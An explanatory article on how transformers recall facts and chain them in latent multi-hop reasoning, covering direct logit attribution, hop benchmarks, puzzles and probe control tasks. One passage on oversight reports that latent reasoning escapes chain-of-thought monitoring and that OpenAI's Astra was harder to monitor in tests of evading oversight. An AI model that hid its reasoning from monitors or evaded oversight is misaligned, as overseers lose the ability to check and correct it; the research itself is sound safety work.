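# Factual recall and multi-step reasoning in transformers as subjects of interpretability research

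## How a transformer computes an answer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text and scores every possible next word or part of a word. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the scores fit real text well. The trained network can correctly complete sentences about Dallas, Texas and Austin, though no engineer typed those facts in and no table inside the network lists them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how such a network gets from input to output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) consider a network understood when researchers can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it.

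In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, a prompt almost identical to "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

### From text to scores

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose each of the prompt's eight words is one token. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then keeps one running vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, of which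 GPT-3 has 96.

At the start the vector at "Dallas" reflects the word Dallas and nothing else in the prompt. The vector at "is" contains nothing about Dallas, which is awkward, because the prediction will come from the vector at "is". Something has to move information between positions, and attention heads do that. Each layer has several heads working side by side, and a head computes, for position *i*:

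head output at *i* = Σ a(*i*, *j*) · x(*j*) · W, summed over all positions *j* up to and including *i*

Here x(*j*) is the vector at position *j*. The attention weights a(*i*, *j*) add up to one and come from comparing the vectors at *i* and *j*. They determine which positions the head reads from. The matrix W, fixed in training, determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from and what it copies are completely separable. Two heads at "is" might have the same attention weights, nearly all on "Dallas", while one copies information about location and the other copies information about spelling. A plot of the attention weights would not show this difference.

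Because the vector at position *i* can only use information from positions up to and including *i*, the vector at "capital", which comes before "Dallas", cannot hold anything about Texas. Only the vectors at "Dallas" and "is" can combine the request for a capital with the name of the city.

After the heads, each layer has an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over hidden units, the neurons:

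MLP output = Σ n(*u*) · v(*u*), where n(*u*) = g(x · k(*u*))

Each neuron *u* has a pattern k(*u*) and a vector v(*u*), both fixed in training. The closer the incoming vector x is to the pattern, the larger the activation n(*u*), which is computed with a simple non-linear function g, and the more of v(*u*) is added to the stream. This works much like a memory with keys and values, which makes MLP layers a natural place to look for stored facts. In a simple case, a neuron's pattern would match Dallas and its vector would point towards Texas, but real neurons are seldom that simple. Lindsey and colleagues note that a typical neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions, probably because of superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

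After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and if the model is correct, "Austin" has the highest probability.

### A sum that researchers can take apart

Heads and MLP layers only ever add to the stream. So the vector that reaches the unembedding is a plain sum:

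final vector at "is" = embedding of "is" + outputs of all heads at "is" + outputs of all MLP layers at "is"

The unembedding is a linear map, which means that applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding up. Write *u* for the unembedding column of "Austin":

logit of "Austin" = (embedding · *u*) + Σ (head output · *u*) + Σ (MLP output · *u*)

Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, the logit for "Austin" can be split into contributions from each component. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and 1 to that of "Houston". The difference of 2 is what matters, since softmax gives the same probabilities when every logit rises by the same amount. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of factual recall, also divides MLP layers into single neurons and each head's output by source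 token. The split by token works because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. It shows how much of a head's contribution to "Austin" came from the word "Dallas" and how much from "capital".

Before the unembedding, the model rescales the vector according to its overall size (layer normalisation), so each component's contribution depends a little on all the others. Ferrando and colleagues show that the contributions can still be added together if one treats the scale as a constant for the given prompt.

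More seriously, the sum records only direct contributions. It covers the position "is", so it omits a component that writes "Texas" into the vector at "Dallas", even though the answer may depend on that component. The sum can also include output that later layers remove. Elhage and colleagues thought such removal likely because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) showed that certain heads in a four-layer transformer consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. An earlier head's large share of the sum is then misleading, because its output is removed before the end.

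### Facts, hops and latent reasoning

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Dallas, state, Texas). Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat the relation as a function that takes the subject to the object, and restrict themselves to relations with only one object, or one that is much the best known. Two facts then chain like functions. Their own example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which goes from the song to Stevie Wonder and from Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula. For Dallas the chain is:

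capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin

Each lookup is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated answer to the first hop and the subject of the second.

A model can write out the bridge entity before it answers, as in "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". These written steps are its chain of thought. It can also give "Austin" as the very next token. In this case, called latent reasoning, any intermediate step is present only in the model's activations, the numbers it computes during the forward pass. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of reasoning "explicit" and "implicit" in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of the field.

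A correct "Austin" does not prove that latent reasoning took place. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the case of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The right answer is the United States, and a model could produce it simply because the actress's name and the country so often occur together in its training text. This is a shortcut: the answer is right and the year 1984 played no part in it. Dallas and Austin must share a great many web pages too. (When Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt, they found a route through Texas and a shortcut working side by side.)

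### Why depth limits the chain

The second hop cannot start until the first has finished, so the number of layers limits how many hops a forward pass can make. Each layer works on what earlier layers have written. If Texas first appears in the stream after layer 20, only layers 21 and above can use it to find Austin. The weights of layer 10 might store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but that would not help, because information in a forward pass never returns to an earlier layer. Copying Texas to another position does not remove this limit. A head in layer 21 can copy it from "Dallas" to "is", but it still arrives at layer 21. Making the layers wider does not help much either, because extra neurons allow more lookups in parallel but not more in sequence.

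A model can get round the fixed number of layers by writing a token. Once it has written "Texas", the word enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and all the layers are available again. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind build a measure on this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. The chain is at most 4,490 operations long for the version of Google's Gemma 3 model with about one billion weights, and at most 11,662 for the 27-billion version. The upper bound is therefore about 2.6 times as high for a model with about 27 times the weights. Most of these operations are stages in adding up long sums, so the figures don't represent thousands of steps of reasoning.

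Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a similar measure in standard transformers:

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream, and S is the length of the text. Doubling L doubles the depth of the computation, while doubling d adds four operations per layer to that depth.

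It is harder to say how many hops fit into a given number of layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, counts each attention layer as one round of communication and concludes that a question with *k* hops usually needs at least *k* rounds. However, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) shows that on one symbolic task the number of possible steps grows exponentially with the number of layers. This is possible when a layer can join many pairs of links at once and the next layer can join the results. There is less scope for this when a lookup in the weights takes Texas as its input, because the lookup can't happen until the model has identified Texas.

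The phrase "a fixed number of layers" also needs a qualifier, because a looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reported that part of OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer. Sheffield and colleagues calculate the depth of such a model by multiplying the depth of one loop by the number of loops. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On those figures, the depth of Astra's computation is still limited, although looping has changed the limit.

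### Where is Texas?

Someone who asks where "Texas" is in this computation may want to know at which layer and position an observer could recover it from the activations, which components the answer "Austin" depends on, or which weights hold the fact that Dallas is in Texas. These could be three different places, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Information can be decodable from a transformer's activations even if the model makes little use of it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small transformers that process nested brackets. Their activations encode the nesting depth, a measure of distance in the nesting structure, and which open bracket must be closed next. When the experimenters erased the directions that encode depth and distance, performance hardly changed. When they blocked the attention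 link that retrieves the open bracket, performance collapsed. These two interventions are not strictly comparable, but the near-zero effect of the erasures does not depend on the comparison.

To learn what the answer depends on, researchers have to change something and watch the output. Damaging a component may change the answer without revealing what the component does, a gap that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Other components may also partly compensate for the damage, which hides how much the damaged one mattered. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to identify causal roles in a 36-layer Qwen model. They asked it which continent a country is in, then separated two parts of the vector at the end of the question, one reflecting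 which country the question names and the other carrying the continent. The country was readable early on, but pushing that part of the vector towards a different country began to alter the continent information only from a later layer, while that information was still forming. A related test on three models gave mixed results, with no sustained effect of this kind in Llama.

A transformer stores facts in its weights, which stay the same for every prompt, while its activations are computed anew each time. If the answer depends on the output of layer 15, the fact may be stored in that layer's weights, or layer 15 may only pass on what layer 6 supplied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that transformers can hold the same information in many components. Different tasks may even rely on different weights for the same fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026)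 found that what a model learns about a fact depends on the task, and then searched for a separate set of heads and neurons for each fact-task pair.

How a model computes an answer matters to anyone trying to correct a fact in it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warns that a successful edit at a location identified by a causal test does not show that the location is necessary, or the best one to edit. If a model answers a two-hop question by reaching Austin through Texas, a correction to either fact should carry over to that question. If it has memorised the two-hop answer separately, correcting the single facts will never be enough, as Yang and colleagues point out in the "Superstition" study. Knowing which method a model uses would also help predict failures, since a model that relies on a shortcut should go wrong where the shortcut gives a different answer from the facts.

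The other motive is oversight. Developers monitor their systems partly through the chain of thought, where latent reasoning does not appear. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pachocki told reporters that the company would need stronger monitoring, and he named monitoring the model's activations as one option.

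## Choosing the test questions and puzzles

The choice of questions can decide the result of a study of latent reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on two-hop questions with written reasoning switched off. All three answered every question correctly when the prompt contained the necessary facts, but only 37% to 64% when they had to recall the facts from training, even though each model had shown that it could recall every fact involved.

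Researchers who search a model's activations for Texas as an intermediate step need questions that the model answers using that step. If the model reaches "Austin" another way, there is no such step to find. Researchers have used questions about real facts, questions about invented facts, and puzzles.

### Facts the model already knows

With real facts, researchers first check that the model knows each hop alone. For the Dallas question, they separately ask which state Dallas is in and what the capital of Texas is. If the model gets either one wrong, its failure on the combined question is not evidence about its ability to chain facts. Detkov and colleagues drop such a chain from that model's evaluation. Each model is therefore tested on a slightly different set of questions, so scores for two models are not strictly comparable.

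Models often fail to answer a multi-hop question even when they can answer each hop separately. In *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of such questions, models that had answered all the separate hops correctly still answered only about 60% of the combined questions directly. Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studies its causes.

Counting the hops also takes some judgement. Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of "17th US president". The phrase appears so often with Andrew Johnson's name that a model may process it as another name for him. A question about the 17th US president's birthday would then be closer to one hop than two.

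Shortcuts are harder to deal with. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who gave the example of Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, built a dataset called SOCRATES from which they tried to remove every question that a model could answer without the bridge entity. Their main filter excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also selected relations and facts carefully, and removed cases where a model might guess a common answer or match part of a name. (A question about which city the University of Sydney is in gives its own answer away.)

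The Dallas question would fail the main filter, but Lindsey and colleagues could still learn from it because they examined the model's internals as well as its output.

On the questions that survived, the best models could combine about 80% of the facts they knew when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the Olympics question. Testing only one type of bridge entity would therefore make latent reasoning seem either reliable or almost absent, depending on the type. Countries are the better place to start when tracing a mechanism, because there is more likely to be one to trace.

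Detkov and colleagues use a filter that takes less work. They reject a chain if Wikidata, a public database of facts, directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, or if the name of an earlier entity contains a later one. This filter seems too weak to stop many shortcuts. For example, one of their sample questions is about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Wikidata may have no direct link between the film and 1946, but many pages about Steven Spielberg mention both. Their scores of 37% to 64% may therefore include some answers reached without the bridge.

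A stricter filter also has drawbacks. It removes famous pairs first, and the model may be less reliable at recalling the more obscure facts that remain. It requires searching something like the model's training text, which most developers do not publish. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) thought that filtering documents on this scale was too difficult to allow strong conclusions about memorisation, so they used invented facts instead.

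### Facts that nobody could have memorised

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of facts about fictional people. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. No web page links Russ to Showing, so a model that answered correctly without writing out steps would have to combine the two facts.

They taught the facts to four models by fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the single facts as well as two-hop questions, answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models to chain facts. For the other 243 chains, the data included only the single facts. With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, this came to 68,580 training examples. They then tested whether the models could answer two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

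Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without the steps, they scored at chance. In the two open models, where Balesni and colleagues could measure probabilities, the right city was hardly more probable than a random answer from the test set.

The second lookup cannot start until the first has finished, so the facts may have been in the wrong layers. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones. This did not help, and neither did an additional training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in layer 10 of 32.

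The result changed when only one of the two facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on real facts about Scala that the model had already learned. They asked for the release year or the creator of Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts (the first hop) and about 65% of the real ones (the second hop). It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. A model that cannot recall a fact about Scala is unlikely to answer a two-hop question that depends on it, so the realistic ceiling was nearer 65% than 100%, and the model reached about three-tenths of that ceiling.

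This is good evidence of latent reasoning, because nobody had written about Nadia's taste in programming languages. But an invented name can leak information about the answer. The paper also gives Finland as an example of such a character's country of birth, and Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname. A leak like this in one of the 17 sets could not explain the whole result, but it would make that set easier.

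Models also succeeded when both invented facts always appeared in the same training document, and Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning. That seems too generous, because they suspect that such documents let the model predict the last entity directly from the first. Invented facts are supposed to rule out shortcuts like this direct link from Russ to Showing. They put the facts in logical order within each document because of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. The reversal curse can also spoil a check on real facts if the single-hop question runs in the opposite direction from the hop.

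The failures are open to doubt too. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups can produce spurious failures, because developers do not normally teach a model facts by fine-tuning it on a few hundred fictional marriages. They could not explain why one real fact made such a difference. Fine-tuning also complicates interpretability because it alters the model, so a mechanism found afterwards may not have been there before.

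### Real facts joined in unlikely ways

In January 2026 Greenblatt tried to avoid both problems by joining real facts in ways that hardly anyone would have written about. A typical question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Others use a number to pick out a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or a Nobel Prize winner by year. For any type of question, always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single hops, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so it had little trouble with the facts themselves.

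When the models had to answer immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Filler tokens raised the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4. After each question, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it adds no layers and doesn't let the model write down an intermediate answer, so this still counts as latent reasoning. Researchers who report accuracy "without chain of thought" should still say whether they used filler, since the effect is so large.

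A separate doubt applies to Gemini 3 Pro because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent reasoning by writing the start of the model's reply, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning was returned with it. Hidden reasoning could still have inflated the scores, and Greenblatt put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%.

In a related test, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and somebody's age at death. It was right 36% of the time on similar questions that then asked for the element whose atomic number matched the sum. The model can recall the two numbers at the same time, but it can look up the element only after adding them, so the number of facts in a question is a poor measure of its depth.

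The choice of facts also affected the results. With facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell slightly, to 53%.

Later models can go further. In September 2026 Subramani tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, at least 20 times each, with no reasoning tokens. In one family of questions, the model had to identify an airport named after an inventor, count the letters in that inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani made the chain longer by describing the starting point less and less directly:

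| How the question identified the city that the airport serves | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described only as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop from 62% to 20% probably reflects the length of the chain. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops, including one or more rare facts, and that Sol can handle two or three. The test was informal and used a small number of home-made questions. Astra's looped design also complicates any comparison, because it may give the model several chances to look up a stored fact.

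Outside researchers can read the activations of open models, but not those of Astra or Gemini. The three open models that Detkov and colleagues highlight scored at most 12% on chains of four or more hops from memory, so two hops is still the sensible length for most interpretability work.

### The case for puzzles

Supporters of puzzles argue that puzzles avoid most of these problems because the correct steps are known, the model cannot have memorised the answers, and a researcher can make a puzzle as easy or as hard as necessary. A researcher can also train a small model on only the puzzle and then analyse every part of the model.

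Panchal (2025), in *Thesis Proposal*, bases a four-year research plan on puzzles and on what he calls ontological tasks. These concern hierarchies of concepts, for instance whether a property of all birds carries over to a newly described kind of bird. Panchal wants to know whether each kind of reasoning is concentrated in certain layers and which circuits carry it out. He also wants to detect errors in the activations before they reach the output, and to correct them. When a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, is no longer confident that the reasoning is valid, the planned system would change the activation h to

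h′ = h + α · v

where v is the average difference between activations from correct and incorrect reasoning, and α sets the strength of the push. The first year is to produce 500 annotated examples. The proposal contains no results, and its expectation that the two kinds of reasoning use partly overlapping circuits is a guess for now.

Panchal chooses puzzles mainly because their solutions can be traced step by step. This helps with checking a written solution, but it helps less with studying latent reasoning, because the model may reach the correct answer by different steps. A sudoku can usually be filled in in many orders, and a transformer can work on several cells at once. Panchal plans to record alternative solutions for each puzzle, but the model may follow none of them. His plan also includes creative puzzles that need insight, and it is hard to see what their known steps would be.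 Two-hop questions about facts also have traceable steps, but puzzles allow longer chains.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* that puzzles rule out memorisation. They used problems in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which school students work out the grammar of languages they have never seen. One problem gives sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with translations. "Ofi'at kowi'ã lhiyohli" means "The dog chases the cat", and "Kowi'at ofi'ã lhiyohli" means "The cat chases the dog". A solver can work out from this pair that the ending 'at marks whoever does the chasing, 'ã marks whoever is being chased, and the verb comes last. Since "Ofi'at shoha" means "The dog stinks", "The cat stinks" should be "Kowi'at shoha".

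According to Fartale and colleagues, such languages are so rare in training data that a model has to infer the rules. This is plausible for Chickasaw, but they do not test it, and a model that has seen little of the language could still have memorised the puzzle. They took their problems from published benchmarks, which later models may well have seen in training. A model is less likely to have memorised newly generated puzzles. Detkov and colleagues, for example, build random networks of points and name each point with two random letters.

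Fartale and colleagues also generated pairs of questions, one meant to require recall and the other reasoning. In their example, the recall question asks for the capital of France. The reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Any language model can answer that from memory, and it could also pick out the only continent in the prompt. The two kinds of question were supposed to have equal length, but here the recall question has 6 words and the reasoning question has 17, so a component that is more active on the reasoning question may be responding to its length. The dataset has only 60 prompts, which is little evidence for the separation the paper reports between recall and reasoning components.

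The claim about difficulty is largely true. In the random networks, Detkov and colleagues can vary the number of points, the number of connections and how far the model has to look. They can also ask for a yes or no, a count, one point or a complete list. But adjustable difficulty is only useful if the model's performance changes gradually. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour of a point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. None could list all the points two steps away in more than 12% of cases. A researcher studying how a model finds points two steps away therefore has few successes to work with.

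The same models answered every two-hop question about facts in the prompt, so "two hops" means something different in the two tests. Each relation in the fact questions has a single answer, such as a film's director. In the networks, a point has three neighbours on average, each with its own neighbours, and the model has to exclude any point that is also directly connected to the starting point.

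Many puzzles also need more steps than a model can take without writing them out. Subramani's 24 questions included a cipher in which each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them, so that "oy" becomes "t". The prompt gave a worked example, but Astra and Sol both failed to decode the message in all 20 attempts. The rule is simple, but the model has to discover it, apply it to every pair and assemble the result before writing its first word. Such a puzzle is a reasonable test if the model can write out its steps, but it then no longer tests latent reasoning.

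The remaining option is a small model trained only on the puzzle. Yao, Du and colleagues did something close to this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, training GPT-2-type models from scratch on artificial questions with two, three and four hops. The models learned to answer without written steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. This would be very hard to learn from commercial models, since nobody outside the companies can control what they are trained on.

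It is less clear which findings carry over from puzzle-trained networks to language models. Balesni and colleagues object that some well-known results on two-hop reasoning come from toy models trained for many passes over the same three-token examples. A language model has to store millions of other facts in the same weights, and its training text rarely presents two-hop questions in neat proportions. A circuit in a puzzle-trained network shows that a transformer can learn to do the task that way, but showing that a language model does so requires separate evidence.

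The most serious objection to using puzzles to study factual recall is that they put their information in the prompt. In a network puzzle, the attention heads can copy the connections from earlier positions, so the model never has to retrieve a fact from its weights. The results in *ImplicitHop* suggest that this makes a large difference. With invented names and all the facts in the prompt, the three models solved at least 94% of three-hop chains. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they solved only 37% to 64% of even two-hop chains. Puzzles can help explain how a model combines pieces of information, but they reveal little about how it retrieves them.

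### A matched set of questions

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an open model uses the state as an intermediate step in questions like the one about Dallas. The state capital is a bad choice for the second hop because Dallas and Austin appear together so often. The state motto, such as "Friendship" for Texas or "Industry" for Utah, is better because pages about Dallas seldom have reason to mention the motto of Texas.

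Even so, each pair needs checking. Wisconsin's motto is "Forward", which looks just as suitable until one remembers that Milwaukee has a professional basketball team. Basketball teams have forwards, so the city and the word occur together in a great many sports reports. The researcher drops Milwaukee and builds the following versions around Dallas:

| Version | Prompt | Bridge | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
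| Main question | The motto of the state containing Dallas is | Texas | Friendship |
| City in another state | The motto of the state containing Provo is | Utah | Industry |
| Another city in Texas | The motto of the state containing Lubbock is | Texas | Friendship |
| Another second hop | The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Texas | Austin |
| First hop alone | Dallas is in the state of | none | Texas |
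| Second hop alone | The motto of the state of Texas is | none | Friendship |
| No city | The motto of the state is | none | none |
| Invented town, real state | Brenlow is in Texas. The motto of the state containing Brenlow is | Texas | Friendship |
| Everything invented | Brenlow is in Ostavia. The motto of Ostavia is Patience. The motto of the state containing Brenlow is | Ostavia | Patience |

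The researcher keeps the main question only if the model gets both single hops right and does not answer "Friendship" when the prompt has no city.

The first four versions help to tell the bridge entity from the answer. Suppose a pattern in the activations is present for Dallas and absent for Provo. It could represent Texas, "Friendship" or Dallas itself. If the pattern is also present for Lubbock, it is not specific to Dallas. If it is still there when the question asks for the capital, it is not specific to "Friendship" either, so it most likely represents Texas. The capital version is also useful because it probably has a shortcut. If damaging the Texas pattern stops the model from giving the correct motto but not from answering "Austin", the model may have been using the shortcut for the capital.

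The versions with Brenlow separate recalling facts from combining them. The model has to recall only the motto when the prompt places Brenlow in Texas, and has nothing to recall when everything is invented. Both versions need decoys, because otherwise the model could copy the only state or motto in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues mix in 16 other chains with the same relations.

The exact wording matters when the researcher swaps activations between prompts. Dallas and Provo should have the same number of tokens, so that every later word is at the same position in both prompts. If they don't, the researcher can use another city in Texas or Utah. The two mottos should start with different tokens, because the researcher will measure the result as the difference between those tokens' logits.

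One city gives very little evidence, so the researcher repeats the set for, say, ten cities in each of six states, which gives 60 main questions. If 50 of them pass the screening and the model answers 20 of those correctly, it has combined the facts in 40% of cases. Dividing by all 60 would count questions where the model doesn't know the facts as failures to combine them. Before looking inside the model, the researcher should also set aside the cities of two states and use them only to test the finished explanation.

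## Reading intermediate results: probes and lenses

Suppose a model completes "The motto of the state containing Dallas is" with "Friendship". If it used Texas as an intermediate step, its activations should represent Texas somewhere before the answer. With 32 layers and eight tokens, one forward pass produces 256 vectors to search, each a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can train a probe to recognise Texas in a vector, or apply a lens, which translates the vector into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary. Some newer methods use a language model to describe the vector in words.

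### Training and checking a probe

To train a probe, the researcher runs many prompts through the model and saves the vector at one layer and position, for instance at "Dallas" after layer 15. The researcher labels each vector with the state that the city is in, trains the probe on most of the vectors without changing the language model, and then measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows how early the state becomes readable.

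The simplest probe is linear:

scores = A · h + b

Here h is the vector, and A has one row of weights for each state. The probe predicts the state with the highest score, so it amounts to one direction per state. A nonlinear probe has a layer of hidden units between the vector and the scores, which allows it to detect a state that no single direction represents. But it can also compute more of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The vector at "Dallas" surely identifies Dallas. A probe could therefore learn from its labels that Dallas goes with Texas, and the researcher would credit the model with a fact that came from the labels.

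Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tried this on ELMo, an older language model, with probes for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe did nearly as well on meaningless labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and barely changed the score on the real task.

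Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. The same problem arises when using probes to find the layer at which an intermediate result such as Texas appears.

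An invented example shows how the control task can help with the motto questions. The researcher sets aside two of the six states, leaving 40 cities in four states, so a guess is right 25% of the time. She writes 25 prompts for each city, trains the probes on 20 of them and tests them on the other five. For the control task, she assigns each city one of the four states at random.

| Test (all figures invented) | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
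|---|---|---|
| True states, new prompts about the same cities | 98% | 99% |
| Random states, new prompts about the same cities | 94% | 98% |
| Selectivity | 4 points | 1 point |
| True states, cities left out of training | 70% | 45% |

The 94% makes the 98% much less impressive. Each vector contains thousands of numbers and there are only forty cities, so even a linear probe can fit almost any labels to them. The last row is more useful, because there the researcher trains the probe on 32 cities and tests it on the other eight, repeating this until every city has been tested. A probe cannot have memorised the state of a city that was not in its training data, so 70% means that the vectors for different cities in Texas have something in common. The common feature might be the state, or it might be that several of the names are Spanish.

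*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the original control tasks for looking nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort it needs.

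A control should also be able to use any shortcut to a high score that the data offers, which may be something other than the word's identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a vector from a written chain of thought would produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The experimenters therefore shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the main probes detected more than position.

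### Readable but not used

A probe that passes every check still shows only that the information is there. Suppose the state lies along a direction d, so that the vector is

h = r + s · d

where s is the amount of state information and r is everything else. A later neuron with pattern k responds to

k · h = k · r + s · (k · d)

If k · d is zero for every later neuron, and the attention heads and the unembedding don't use d either, then s can take any value without affecting the answer. A probe along d would still read s perfectly.

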